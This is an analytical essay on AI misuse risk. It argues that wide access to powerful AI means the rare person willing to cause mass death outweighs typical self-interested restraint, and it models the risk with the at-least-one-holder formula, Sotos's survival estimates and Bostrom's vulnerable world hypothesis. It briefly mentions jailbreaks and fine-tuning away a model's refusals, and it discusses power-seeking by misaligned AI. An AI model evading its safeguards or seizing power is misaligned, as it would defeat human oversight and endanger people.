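# Why wide access to powerful AI weakens reliance on misusers' self-interest

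## What is the self-interest argument, and when does it hold?

Discussions of catastrophic risk from AI usually separate misuse from loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause serious harm, and the system does what they ask. In loss of control, an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend, and people cannot stop it. Either could in principle lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity goes extinct or never recovers from a collapse or a loss of control over the future.

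According to the self-interest argument, misuse is a lesser threat to humanity as a whole than AI systems themselves. People who misuse AI want to stay alive and keep a world worth living in, whereas an AI system might have neither goal. Critics mostly accept this description of people, but argue that if millions can use a destructive capability, one person who doesn't fit it may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

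### Obedient AI and misaligned AI

Misuse depends on a fairly obedient AI system. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) starts from a common first approximation of alignment: an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. This definition doesn't require those wants to be good, so a system aligned with a fraudster helps with fraud. A misaligned system has goals that differ from the ones its designers meant to give it. A would-be misuser can't do much with such a system, because a plan with many steps fails if the system keeps pursuing something else.

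Real systems fall somewhere in between. Developers train them to be helpful but to refuse dangerous requests, and users get around the refusals with "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to comply despite its training. Someone who has the model's parameters can also train the refusals away. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore consider "open-weight" release, in which the developer publishes the parameters, the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. The potential for misuse depends on whether the model obeys its user, regardless of what the developer intended.

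*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) sorts AI disasters by who wanted the outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error. The self-interest argument has obvious appeal under this classification, because a misuse catastrophe requires someone to want it, and few people seem likely to want the end of humanity.

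The self-interest argument works best against deliberate harm. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks* also counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as misuse, and self-interest protects people much less from recklessness, since a person can take risks with something they badly want to keep.

### The argument step by step

Nobody seems to have set out the self-interest argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction.

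1. Everyone who misuses AI is a human being.
2. Human beings want to stay alive and to enjoy what they gain.
3. Human extinction, or a collapse without recovery, would defeat both of those aims.
4. People who misuse AI will therefore stop short of causing either.
5. A misaligned AI has no such stake in human survival, so nothing comparable holds it back.
6. Misuse is therefore less likely than loss of control to end in existential catastrophe.

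The closest thing to a plain statement of steps 2 to 4 comes from an informal online discussion among people who worry about AI. Someone asked whether a human with a less powerful AI might wreck civilization before a very powerful AI arrived. Another participant thought this possible but unlikely. They argued that most humans do not want to destroy civilization, and that before one of the exceptions gets an AI strong enough to do it on command, someone else will have an AI strong enough to do it on its own. They also pointed to nuclear and biological weapons, saying that about a hundred actors have had the means to destroy the world for decades and none has wanted to.

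The self-interest argument depends as much on timing as on human nature. It allows for exceptions but assumes they will come late. The participant acknowledges that this assumes AI will not take several decades to go from dangerous to overwhelming. The argument also seems weaker the sooner the public gets access to the AI that the leading laboratories have.

Other people rank misuse lower, or doubt that it could end humanity, without appealing to self-interest. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists loss of control among its core problems and catastrophic AI misuse among its "emerging priorities", but the list doesn't cite misusers' motives as a reason. Its profile of the problem, *Catastrophic AI misuse*, acknowledges that state and non-state actors could use AI-developed weapons to cause human extinction. In contrast, *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an online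 post, argues that people will command AI systems to do harm well before misalignment becomes the main danger, and that humanity has to survive that period first. Someone replying to the post accepts that people will abuse AI that falls short of superintelligence, but doubts that the harm would reach existential scale. That objection is about what misusers could do, so it doesn't depend on whether they want to survive.

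Step 5 needs its own support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that an AI with poorly aligned values could pursue "goals that no human being desires". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this idea using the instrumental convergence thesis, which they take from Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro. According to this thesis, more power and resources make success more likely for a wide range of final goals. A capable enough system therefore has a reason to take power from humans, almost regardless of its final goals.

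They consider two objections. One is that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power would. The other is that a trained system may run on competing habits, each triggered by context, and not maximize anything. They answer that artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities, would have to be able to plan, and that a planner will notice how useful power is. But they concede that a system with closed-ended goals, such as "have fun tonight", may have less reason to take over. One could add that an AI would have a reason to keep some people alive for as long as it relied on them to run the power stations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or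 that it poses none. So step 5 is safest as the modest claim that a misaligned AI *may* lack a restraint that nearly every human has.

### Where self-interest restrains people

Steps 1 to 4 look right for most of the people who might misuse AI. A thief who breaks into bank accounts needs the banks to keep working and somewhere to spend the money. A company that cuts corners wants customers next year. A dictator wants subjects, taxes and an obedient army, and a group plotting a coup hopes to take over a functioning state. All of them use harm as a means to some other goal, and enough harm would make that goal impossible. They may do terrible things, including killing a great many people, but they have reason to stop well before killing everyone.

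Deterrence strengthens self-interested restraint by threatening an attacker with a loss greater than anything they could gain from the attack. This requires conditions that governments with nuclear weapons happen to meet. The victim can usually tell who attacked, and the attacker has cities, territory and a regime to lose. There are also few such governments, two in 1950 and nine today, so each can watch the others and bargain with them.

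Hardly anyone can launch an all-out nuclear attack alone, a point that came up in the same online discussion. Other people, who also want to live, have to carry out the order, so a leader who had stopped caring about survival would need help from many who still cared. Eight decades without a nuclear exchange are therefore at least as much evidence about a handful of governments with internal checks as about human nature. It isn't obvious how much of that evidence applies to a capability that one person could use without help.

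### Misuse to gain power and misuse to destroy

How much self-interest restrains a person depends on what that person wants. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separates misuse by small actors, chiefly with biological and cyber weapons, from misuse by large actors, which could end in global totalitarianism. He calls these "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power", as reported in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI*. Richard Ngo similarly argues in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that misuse is a radically different problem depending on which actors are responsible.

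Someone who wants power fits the description in steps 2 to 4 and will not knowingly cause extinction. But a person can cause an existential catastrophe and survive it. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out an argument on which permanent human disempowerment by AI would count as an existential catastrophe. A permanent human tyranny seems to qualify on similar grounds, and the tyrant would survive and enjoy it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "AGI misuse catastrophe" mainly for this outcome, in which whoever controls an AI able to dominate humanity uses it to subjugate everyone else. Self-interest pushes people towards that outcome. Step 6 therefore claims more than the earlier steps can support, since they cover extinction and collapse but not permanent subjugation.

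Grace describes a less obvious gap in the self-interest argument. AI might satisfy one group's wishes by using up distant or future resources that the group neither owns nor cares about. This could happen without anyone wanting a catastrophe or acting against their own interest.

By contrast, a person who wants to destroy may have mass death as their whole aim, and may have accepted that they will die too. A *holder* is a person or group able to use a given destructive capability from start to finish. An *outlier* is a holder willing to cause mass death even if it means sacrificing their own life or interests. Warning an outlier that there will be nothing left to enjoy won't deter them.

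### The unstated premise

Step 2 is a generalization like "dogs have four legs", which remains true despite a few exceptions. Step 4 is a prediction about everyone who misuses AI, so a few exceptions could make it false. Since some people plainly do not want to live, the argument works only if the motives of *typical* people with access to powerful AI determine what happens.

The self-interest argument assumes that typical people determine how a capability is used, which is sometimes true. If a weapon takes a whole ministry or a large laboratory to build and use, typical people can often block it, because enough of them will refuse, tell others or stall. If only three people hold a capability and a government has vetted all three, probably none of them is an outlier. The assumption fails when a great many people hold a capability and any of them can use it alone, because the result then depends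 almost entirely on the most extreme person in the group.

The typical misuser may also not act out of rational self-interest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that most individual bad actors are disturbed people, so "almost by definition their behavior is unpredictable and irrational". This is an executive's judgement, unsupported by any count of cases. Still, people who attempt mass murder are not a random sample of humanity, so we can't reliably infer their motives from what most people want.

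Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach the same weakness through a dilemma. If developers build misaligned AGI, it may take over. If they build aligned AGI, people may use it to dominate or harm others. Reducing one risk would then increase the other. They see two possible ways out of the dilemma. An AI aligned with every being whose interests count morally would not ignore any of them. Partial alignment might also be enough to prevent a takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely, though it could instead leave both risks high. In practice, they argue, several influential alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, make a system easier to steer for whoever controls it, and so plausibly raise the risk of misuse.

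They call it "plausible if not overwhelmingly likely" that some ordinary users will have nefarious purposes. They add that if AGI arrives while its safeguards are still porous, some ill-motivated actor seems likely to misuse it catastrophically eventually. This bears directly on the self-interest argument because it doesn't depend on any assumption about the average user.

But the remark does not make it nearly certain that outliers exist, because "nefarious" also covers swindlers and propagandists, whom self-interest does restrain. The step from a bad user to a catastrophe also depends on defining AGI as a system at least as able as a group of very capable people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say the language models available when they wrote may not be enough to spread biological weapons widely, because making such weapons also takes laboratory know-how and equipment that most interested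 people cannot get. They describe the whole question as speculative.

### What wide access means now

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect social conditions to matter more for misuse than for a sudden AI takeover, and one condition they name is how many people have access. Ordinary AI products already have a very large number of users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. In October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The two figures cover different periods, and many people presumably use both companies' products, so adding them would overstate the total.

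Most people with an account may never use the strongest models, so having an account does not make someone a holder. According to Rijo, free Gemini accounts lost the Flash and Pro models on 9 October and kept only Flash-Lite, and consumers need a paid plan to use Gemini 4 Argon. Google at first gave Gemini 4 Carbon, which its chief executive called its strongest frontier model, only to a group of trusted cyber defenders. To misuse a strong model, someone with access still has to get past its refusals, and then needs things a chatbot can't supply, such as materials, equipment, practical skill and enough time without anyone noticing.

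Any capability that could kill on a vast scale therefore has far fewer than a billion holders, and perhaps very few. But that number could grow. A company can open a restricted model to the public in an afternoon, and once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies.

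## Why does the number of holders matter more than the typical motive?

Suppose N people hold the same destructive capability, and each has the same small probability p of using it for mass killing in a given year. Any one of them gets through the year without doing so with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, so that what one does gives no information about the others, the probability that all N refrain is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one of them acts, and the probability of that is

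1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np). The probability that at least one holder acts is then roughly 1 − e^(−Np), where Np is the expected number of acts per year. While Np is well below 1, the risk is about equal to Np, so doubling the number of holders doubles the risk. As Np rises above 1, the risk grows more slowly and approaches certainty.

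In the table below, p is one in a million a year. The median wait is the time by which there is an even chance that someone has acted.

| Holders (N) | Expected acts per year (Np) | Chance that at least one acts within a year | Median wait for the first act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% | about 350,000 years |
| 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 231 years |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | about 8 months |
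| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain | about 6 hours |

In every row, each person would take a million years, on average, to use the capability. Only the number of people changes, and that is enough to turn a negligible risk into a near-certain one.

The case of 3,000 holders comes from *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021), where they are molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilization. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks a yearly chance of one in a million is probably too low for them, but he gives no count of cases to support that. He counts two people who could trigger a global catastrophe with nuclear weapons, leaving out everyone who would have to carry out their orders. The table is best read as a demonstration of how risk grows with N. It does not establish how likely a real person is to act or whether one act would be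 enough.

Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding holders. Three thousand holders over ten years produce the same risk as 30,000 over one year, about 3% at this value of p. The median waits assume that N stays fixed. If the number of holders started at 3,000 and doubled every year, the cumulative risk would reach 50% in the eighth year instead of the 231st.

However, each new holder adds less risk than the one before. Sotos calculates that the 3,001st holder shortens the median wait for a disaster by 28 days and the 30,001st by less than seven hours. (He uses this to argue that a superintelligence would add little to a world already full of dangerous people.) Restricting access therefore reduces the chance of a disaster most while there are still few holders. If each holder had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, cutting a billion holders to half a billion would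 still leave disaster practically certain.

### The median and the sum

Real holders won't all have the same p, so the chance that nobody acts is the product of each person's chance of refraining. When the probabilities of acting are small, this product is close to e raised to minus their sum. Sotos therefore counts someone three times as likely to act as the baseline as three baseline people. This is a good approximation as long as nobody's yearly probability exceeds about 0.1.

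So the risk depends on the *sum* of the individual probabilities, or equivalently on their average multiplied by N. The median, which is the probability for the person in the middle of the ranking, doesn't enter into it. Imagine a million holders, of whom 999,999 have no chance of acting and one is certain to act. The median is zero and disaster is certain. The average is one in a million, exactly as in the table's third row, but the chance of disaster has gone from 63% to 100%. (The exponential shortcut fails here, because a probability of 1 is not small.)

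The result is similar for a less extreme group. Suppose 999,000 holders each have a yearly probability of one in a billion, and the other thousand each have one in a thousand. The thousand contribute 99.9% of the total. Halving everyone else's probability would barely change the risk, whereas removing the thousand would cut it from about 63% a year to about 0.1%.

Sotos considers the possibility that ending civilization would take a billion dollars, and counts 2,755 people and families who had that much in 2021. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilization in any given year, its median survival time would be 251 years. If one of them had a 15% yearly chance instead, it would be 4.2 years. The median billionaire poses the same tiny risk in both cases, but in the second a single person accounts for about 98% of the danger.

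If no holder has a large probability of acting, the chance that nobody acts in a given year depends little on how unevenly a given total probability is spread among holders. If half of a million holders have a probability of zero and the other half two in a million, the average is still one in a million. The chance that nobody acts is lower than if all holders were alike, but by less than one part in a million. For a fixed average, variation always lowers this chance, but the effect is large only when some individuals are close to certain to act.

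The self-interest argument gives a good reason to think that p is close to zero for most people, which makes the sum smaller than it would otherwise be. But the sum also includes everyone for whom the argument fails, and what they add to it doesn't shrink if typical people are more attached to life than we supposed. To rescue the conclusion, a defender would need evidence that the average p, including the extremes, is small compared with one divided by the number of holders. An average of one in a million is reassuring with two holders, but with a million holders it brings the sum to one, which is alarming.

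The same arithmetic applies if outliers are a fixed kind of person and not ordinary people on a very bad day. Let q be the share of outliers in the population from which holders come. The chance that a group of N contains at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With one outlier per million people, three randomly chosen holders almost certainly include none, while a million include at least one with probability 63%. A group with no outliers stays safe until its membership changes, whereas a group of ordinary people who might each snap faces the risk again every year. Wide access to AI would presumably involve a lot of turnover, as people come of age, fall ill or get their first account, so the two cases may not differ much in practice.

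### How long would a civilization last?

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos 2019, preprint 2017) builds a model of survival from this formula. Its two parameters are E, the number of people or groups able to end a civilization, and P, the probability that each of them does so in a given year. They correspond to N and p above, except that P counts only attempts that succeed.

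The chance that the civilization still exists after y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, which for small P is about 0.7/(EP), where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. The average survival time is longer, just under 1/(EP), because a few civilizations last a very long time.

P is a guess about psychology and society, but Sotos tries to estimate E from data. He uses published work in genetics as a proxy for the ability to make a civilization-ending pathogen, and searches PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for articles from 2008 to 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. The search yields about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appear on five or more papers. The next table shows the results of his formula for both counts and for the billionaires, at two values of P.

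| Who counts as able to act | E | Median survival if P is one in a million | Median survival if P is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and families with $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years | about 250,000 years |
| Authors of five or more genetics papers | about 180,000 | just under 4 years | about 3,900 years |
| All authors found | about 1.56 million | about 5 months | about 440 years |

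The answer changes by a factor of several hundred down a column and by a factor of a thousand across a row, so someone who chooses the inputs can reach almost any conclusion. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* gives a median of decades to centuries, using values of P that Sotos considers optimistic.

The proxy for E looks weak, because someone with five papers in genetics can't necessarily build a weapon. Many authors contribute only the statistics or one laboratory measurement to a paper, and most will have worked on something remote from infectious disease. Several people can share a name, and one person can publish under different versions of theirs. The count also misses people in companies or state programmes who never publish. Sotos concedes that "sophisticated knowledge" has no clear definition and that knowledge alone may not be enough, which is why he also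 counts billionaires. But few people have both the knowledge and the money, and a holder in the sense used here needs everything the act requires, so the true value of E when he wrote may have been zero.

The model's most useful result is probably a threshold, because it doesn't depend on knowing either parameter. If a society accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years and there are a million holders, P has to stay below about one in a billion a year, a thousand times lower than in the first table. In general, the highest acceptable P is about 1/(1,000 × the number of holders). For 3,000 holders it is one in three million, and for a billion it is one in a trillion.

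It would be very hard to tell whether a population meets that standard. Even with no incidents, it takes about three billion holder-years (holders multiplied by years) to show with 95% confidence that P is below one in a billion. A million holders would have to go 3,000 years without an incident. Nobody could establish in advance, from a track record alone, that access on that scale was safe. Other evidence would be needed, such as the rate of mass murder in the general population, and inferring P from that rate would need its own justification.

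### The silence of the sky

Sotos's paper also tries to explain the Fermi paradox, which is that we see no sign of other civilizations even though they might have arisen around a huge number of stars. Cooper (2013) had already connected the paradox with biological weapons in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*. He argues that every civilization that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use the computers that built its rockets to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry. It will then destroy itself when "some individual" uses the technology to design a pathogen that kills everyone. Cooper's argument requires only one such individual per civilization, whatever the rest are like.

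Sotos reports that Cooper's calculation gives a civilization about 8,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with the parameters he attributes to Cooper. Those parameters imply about a thousand attacks a year. If a single attack were enough to end a civilization, the civilization would last about nine hours on average. Eight thousand years at that rate would mean eight million attacks, and civilization would have to survive nearly all of them. Alternatively, the number of attacks may fall as the population does, and 8,000 years might be how long a small remnant survives. Either way, the figure can't be used to check Sotos's much shorter estimates.

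Both explanations require civilizations to destroy themselves almost without exception. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, raise this objection to theories of this kind: if only 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, there could still be plenty left to see. The at-least-one formula could produce a high enough rate of self-destruction. The share of civilizations surviving halves with each median lifetime, so after 80 of them only about one in 10^24 remains. With a median of 231 years, that would take about 18,500 years, which is very short on an astronomical scale.

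But the halving continues only if E and P stay constant. A civilization that restricted access or found a good defence in its first few centuries would escape, and even a small fraction of civilizations doing so would bring the paradox back. Sandberg and colleagues also argue that there is nothing to explain, because an empty galaxy is not very surprising once we properly account for how little anyone knows about the origin of life. They conclude that the paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about human survival. If they are right, the absence of any sign of other civilizations provides little or no support for a high P.

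### Not knowing p

Sandberg and colleagues' reasoning for that result applies directly to holders. They start with a toy model in which the probability of intelligent life arising at a star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is unknown, but equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a probability of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 cases of intelligent life on average, and the chance of it having none would be 3.7 × 10^−44.

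They then draw the nine factors at random from their ranges, repeatedly, instead of fixing them at the midpoint. The galaxy is then empty in about 21% of the draws. Several factors are sometimes low together, which makes their product so small that the galaxy can be empty even with 100 billion stars. The midpoint calculation treated a guess as known, and the error compounded because every star shares the same unknown factors.

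Holders of a dangerous capability may share an unknown p in this way. Suppose there are a million of them and p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. A quiet year is certain if p is zero and has about a 14% chance if p is two in a million, so the overall chance is the average, 57%. Putting the average p of one in a million into the formula instead gives 37%, which is too low.

The difference grows with time. Over ten years, the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000 when calculated from the average, but about 50% when the cases are taken separately, because the harmless case remains harmless. If p is uncertain, a year without an act is also evidence about its value. The first such year raises the probability that p is zero from 50% to 88%.

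This is somewhat reassuring for people who trust self-interest. The near-certainties in the first table come from treating p as known, but nobody knows p. Someone who thinks there is a fair chance that *no one* with the capability would ever use it should not accept that a million holders make disaster inevitable.

Uncertainty about p raises the estimated chance of survival compared with a calculation from the average p, but it can easily lower it compared with a calculation from one's best guess. Suppose someone is 90% confident that p is one in a billion and gives a 10% chance that it is one in a million. With a million holders, the best guess implies a yearly risk of 0.1%. Including both possibilities raises the risk to 6.4%, nearly all of it from the less likely one. Someone who says that misusers would surely never go so far is usually reporting a best guess, but the risk also depends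 on how wrong that guess might be.

The 57% in the earlier example reflects our uncertainty about p. The actual value of p is fixed, so the million holders are either safe or have a 14% chance of getting through the year without incident. Handing out the capability would settle which is true, but it would risk causing the harm.

### Holders who influence one another

The formula's result depends most on the assumption that holders act independently, which is not literally true of people. Even without independence, the chance that at least one holder acts can't be lower than the highest individual probability or higher than the sum of all of them. If each of a million holders has a one-in-a-million chance of acting, the overall chance could be anywhere from one in a million to certainty. The lowest value would require all million to act on exactly the same occasions, which is implausible,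 but weaker connections between holders can still move the result far from the 63% that independence gives.

One kind of connection is a shared cause that makes many holders more dangerous at once, such as a war, an apocalyptic movement or a newly published way around a model's refusals. Suppose each year has a one-in-ten chance of such an event, and p is ten in a million in those years and zero in the rest. The long-run average is still one in a million. A million holders then have a 90% chance of getting through a given year, compared with 37% when p is the same every year, but only about a 35% chance of getting through a decade. Bunching the danger this way tends to delay disaster, but it doesn't make the capability safe to hold indefinitely. A run of peaceful years is also weaker evidence that the next will be peaceful than it seems.

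Attacks may also inspire copies. People who plan mass killings sometimes study earlier ones, so a failed or limited attack could raise p for everyone who hears about it. Copying affects how to interpret the record more than it affects the risk of a first attack. If half of all attempts are imitations, dividing total attempts by the number of holders overstates how often someone acts unprompted. If there is one attempt a year on average and each original is followed by one copy in the same year, there is only half an original a year. The chance of a year with no attempts is then 61%, instead of the 37% expected if attempts were independent. If the copies are added to an unchanged number of originals, that chance stays at 37% and the other years have more attempts.

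A first attack could also provoke a crackdown. Governments might withdraw a capability from most of its holders, and going from a million holders to 3,000 would cut the yearly risk in the first table from 63% to 0.3%. Withdrawal would work for a model that a company runs on its own computers, but not for an open-weight model that people have already copied. It would also help only if the first attack failed or did limited damage. If the first attack is itself the catastrophe, later copycat attacks or crackdowns don't affect its probability.

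## When would one person be enough?

The at-least-one formula gives the chance that some holder acts, but not how much damage one act would do, which depends on the technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. A ball can't be put back once it is drawn, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

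### Easy nukes

In his main illustration, Bostrom asks what would have happened if the laws of physics had let people make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but turning that idea into a bomb takes material so hard to produce that few states have managed it.

Szilard would have wanted to keep his discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would have left many expelled researchers wondering why. Some would have worked it out, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. Eventually any inventive science student could have built a bomb.

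In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live without electricity or glass and under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down and factions fight nuclear wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. The danger returns whenever a recovering society relearns how to make glass and generate electricity.

Some of the possible attackers have ordinary motives. Bostrom's list includes nihilists and people with delusions, but also extortionists, people who want revenge and people who are merely curious. An extortionist intends to survive and spend the money. Self-interest gives him a reason not to kill everyone, but little reason to spare a city he doesn't live in. A few hundred people like him could devastate civilization without wanting to, so the self-interest argument can fail even if nobody is willing to die.

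### What the hypothesis claims

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that are extremely likely to devastate civilization, unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses that phrase for a world that, like ours, has three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
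2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states largely follow what they see as their own interest, but a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

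The self-interest argument describes the majority in the third feature but not the remaining minority. "Outliers" here means roughly the people in that minority who also have the capability.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts global GDP by more than half for over a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic, but far short of extinction. He uses this threshold because he is asking how much surveillance and world government people should accept, and preventing such a disaster might justify a lot of both. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that requires an existential catastrophe, but he doesn't pursue it. Evidence for the standard version therefore isn't necessarily evidence that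 misuse could end humanity.

The hypothesis is a prediction about what will happen if development continues and the world stays semi-anarchic, and it doesn't specify a technology or a date. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't try to show that AI is a black ball, and his examples of individuals causing mass destruction come from nuclear physics and biotechnology. Anyone who applies the hypothesis to AI misuse has to show separately that AI gives many people the ability to cause mass destruction.

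### Ease and destructiveness

In Bostrom's classification, a Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, under semi-anarchic conditions, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilization. The more destructive a single use is, the harder the technology can be to use and still create this vulnerability. Bostrom illustrates the trade-off with three imaginary cases.

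| Case | Effort required | Result of one success | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One unskilled person, one afternoon | A portable thermonuclear weapon | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, one year | One bulky, much weaker bomb | Perhaps not |
| Moderately easy "bio-doom" | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Billions of deaths | Yes |

The last two cases require the same effort, but most cities would probably survive in one, while a single success is enough in the other. Bostrom thinks the bio-doom case would probably destroy civilization within a few years. He points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

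With very easy nukes, devastation requires hundreds of attacks, but the attackers don't have to cooperate or even know of one another. Bostrom expects there would be enough attackers because any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do such a thing, and a first attack would raise that chance by putting the idea in everyone's mind. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to attack and couldn't be deterred by any threat, but he doesn't support the figure with a count of cases.

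If one person in a million is an outlier, several hundred outliers would require several hundred million holders. A weapon that destroys one city would therefore have to be available to a sizeable share of humanity before outliers alone could devastate civilization with it. One person is literally enough only with a weapon that kills billions in one use, and a million holders of such a weapon would probably include at least one outlier.

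### When ordinary motives are enough

Some disasters in Bostrom's other types need no apocalyptic residual. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. His example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, both superpowers put missiles on submarines that the other side couldn't reliably find, so whoever attacked first could expect a counterattack. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first would have come through fairly well and the other would have perished. The leaders' wish to survive would then have given each side a reason to strike first, making war more likely.

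In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects a saving of less than 1% would tempt half the world. No single person's restraint would prevent the disaster, so a self-interested person has little reason to hold back.

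These cases count against step 4 of the self-interest argument, that people stop short of anything that would destroy what they want. People may not stop if they fear that someone else will act first, or if stopping would make no difference.

Only some of this counts as misuse. A government that used AI to launch a first strike would be deliberately causing serious harm. Bostrom's real-world example of Type-2a involving AI is a race to build superintelligence. The leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. That race would more naturally end in loss of control than in misuse.

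A ruler's self-interest might also stop protecting their own subjects. Bostrom imagines a dictator with AI police who can crush any revolt and robots that do the work, so that killing a large part of the population would no longer bring the dictator down. He adds that in many such scenarios the dictator would also have less to gain from killing, because automation would produce enough wealth to keep everyone comfortable for a small fraction of national income.

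Bostrom's remaining type, Type-0, covers accidents, such as a physics experiment with a hidden flaw in its safety analysis. In that case, nobody wants harm or faces a bad incentive.

### Is there a black ball?

In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that if technology were steadily making small groups more dangerous, there should be some record of it. Many people in the technology world had told him that guns, germs, planes and hacking let individuals do ever more damage, but he had yet to see data showing such a trend over time. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg looked at an index of weapons' killing power, which rises steeply up to the hydrogen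 bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons have about the same killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

This is decent evidence against a Type-1 vulnerability developing gradually, but weaker evidence against one appearing suddenly. If easy nukes had been possible, nobody could have foreseen them from a chart of the damage individuals had done up to 1932. One of Hanson's readers also objected to counting the cost of building a weapon, because a thief doesn't pay it. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model doesn't pay for its training either. The point about support teams seems harder to answer, though it would be weaker if AI could do much of the team's work.

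The reply about sudden discoveries makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a peaceful history of any length is consistent with it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist broadly sympathetic to Bostrom, accepts that the hypothesis isn't empirically testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Someone could refute the opposite view by inventing a cheap device that wiped us out, but even that wouldn't show that the disaster had been close to inevitable. Nielsen still thinks that knowledge can make the hypothesis more or less plausible.

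Nielsen sketches a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating, to show how a danger could stay hidden. Fire would be almost unknown there, so the inhabitants would have no reason to fear it. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread across the sands and burned everything in its path. (Nielsen notes that he hasn't done the detailed calculations.) The example also counters the argument that any easy route to catastrophe would already have occurred naturally. Random processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, but a person who understands the chemistry can search where the dangerous ones are likely to be.

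The magnesium planet shows that a vulnerable world is conceivable, but not whether ours is one. Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, we are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He sees a continuum between vulnerable and friendly worlds, and thinks many technologists assume ours is at the friendly end without arguing for it. He suggests that people's views on this seem to depend a great deal on their training, since physicists and biologists have seen simple rules produce enormous surprises and economists mostly have not.

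### From mass death to extinction

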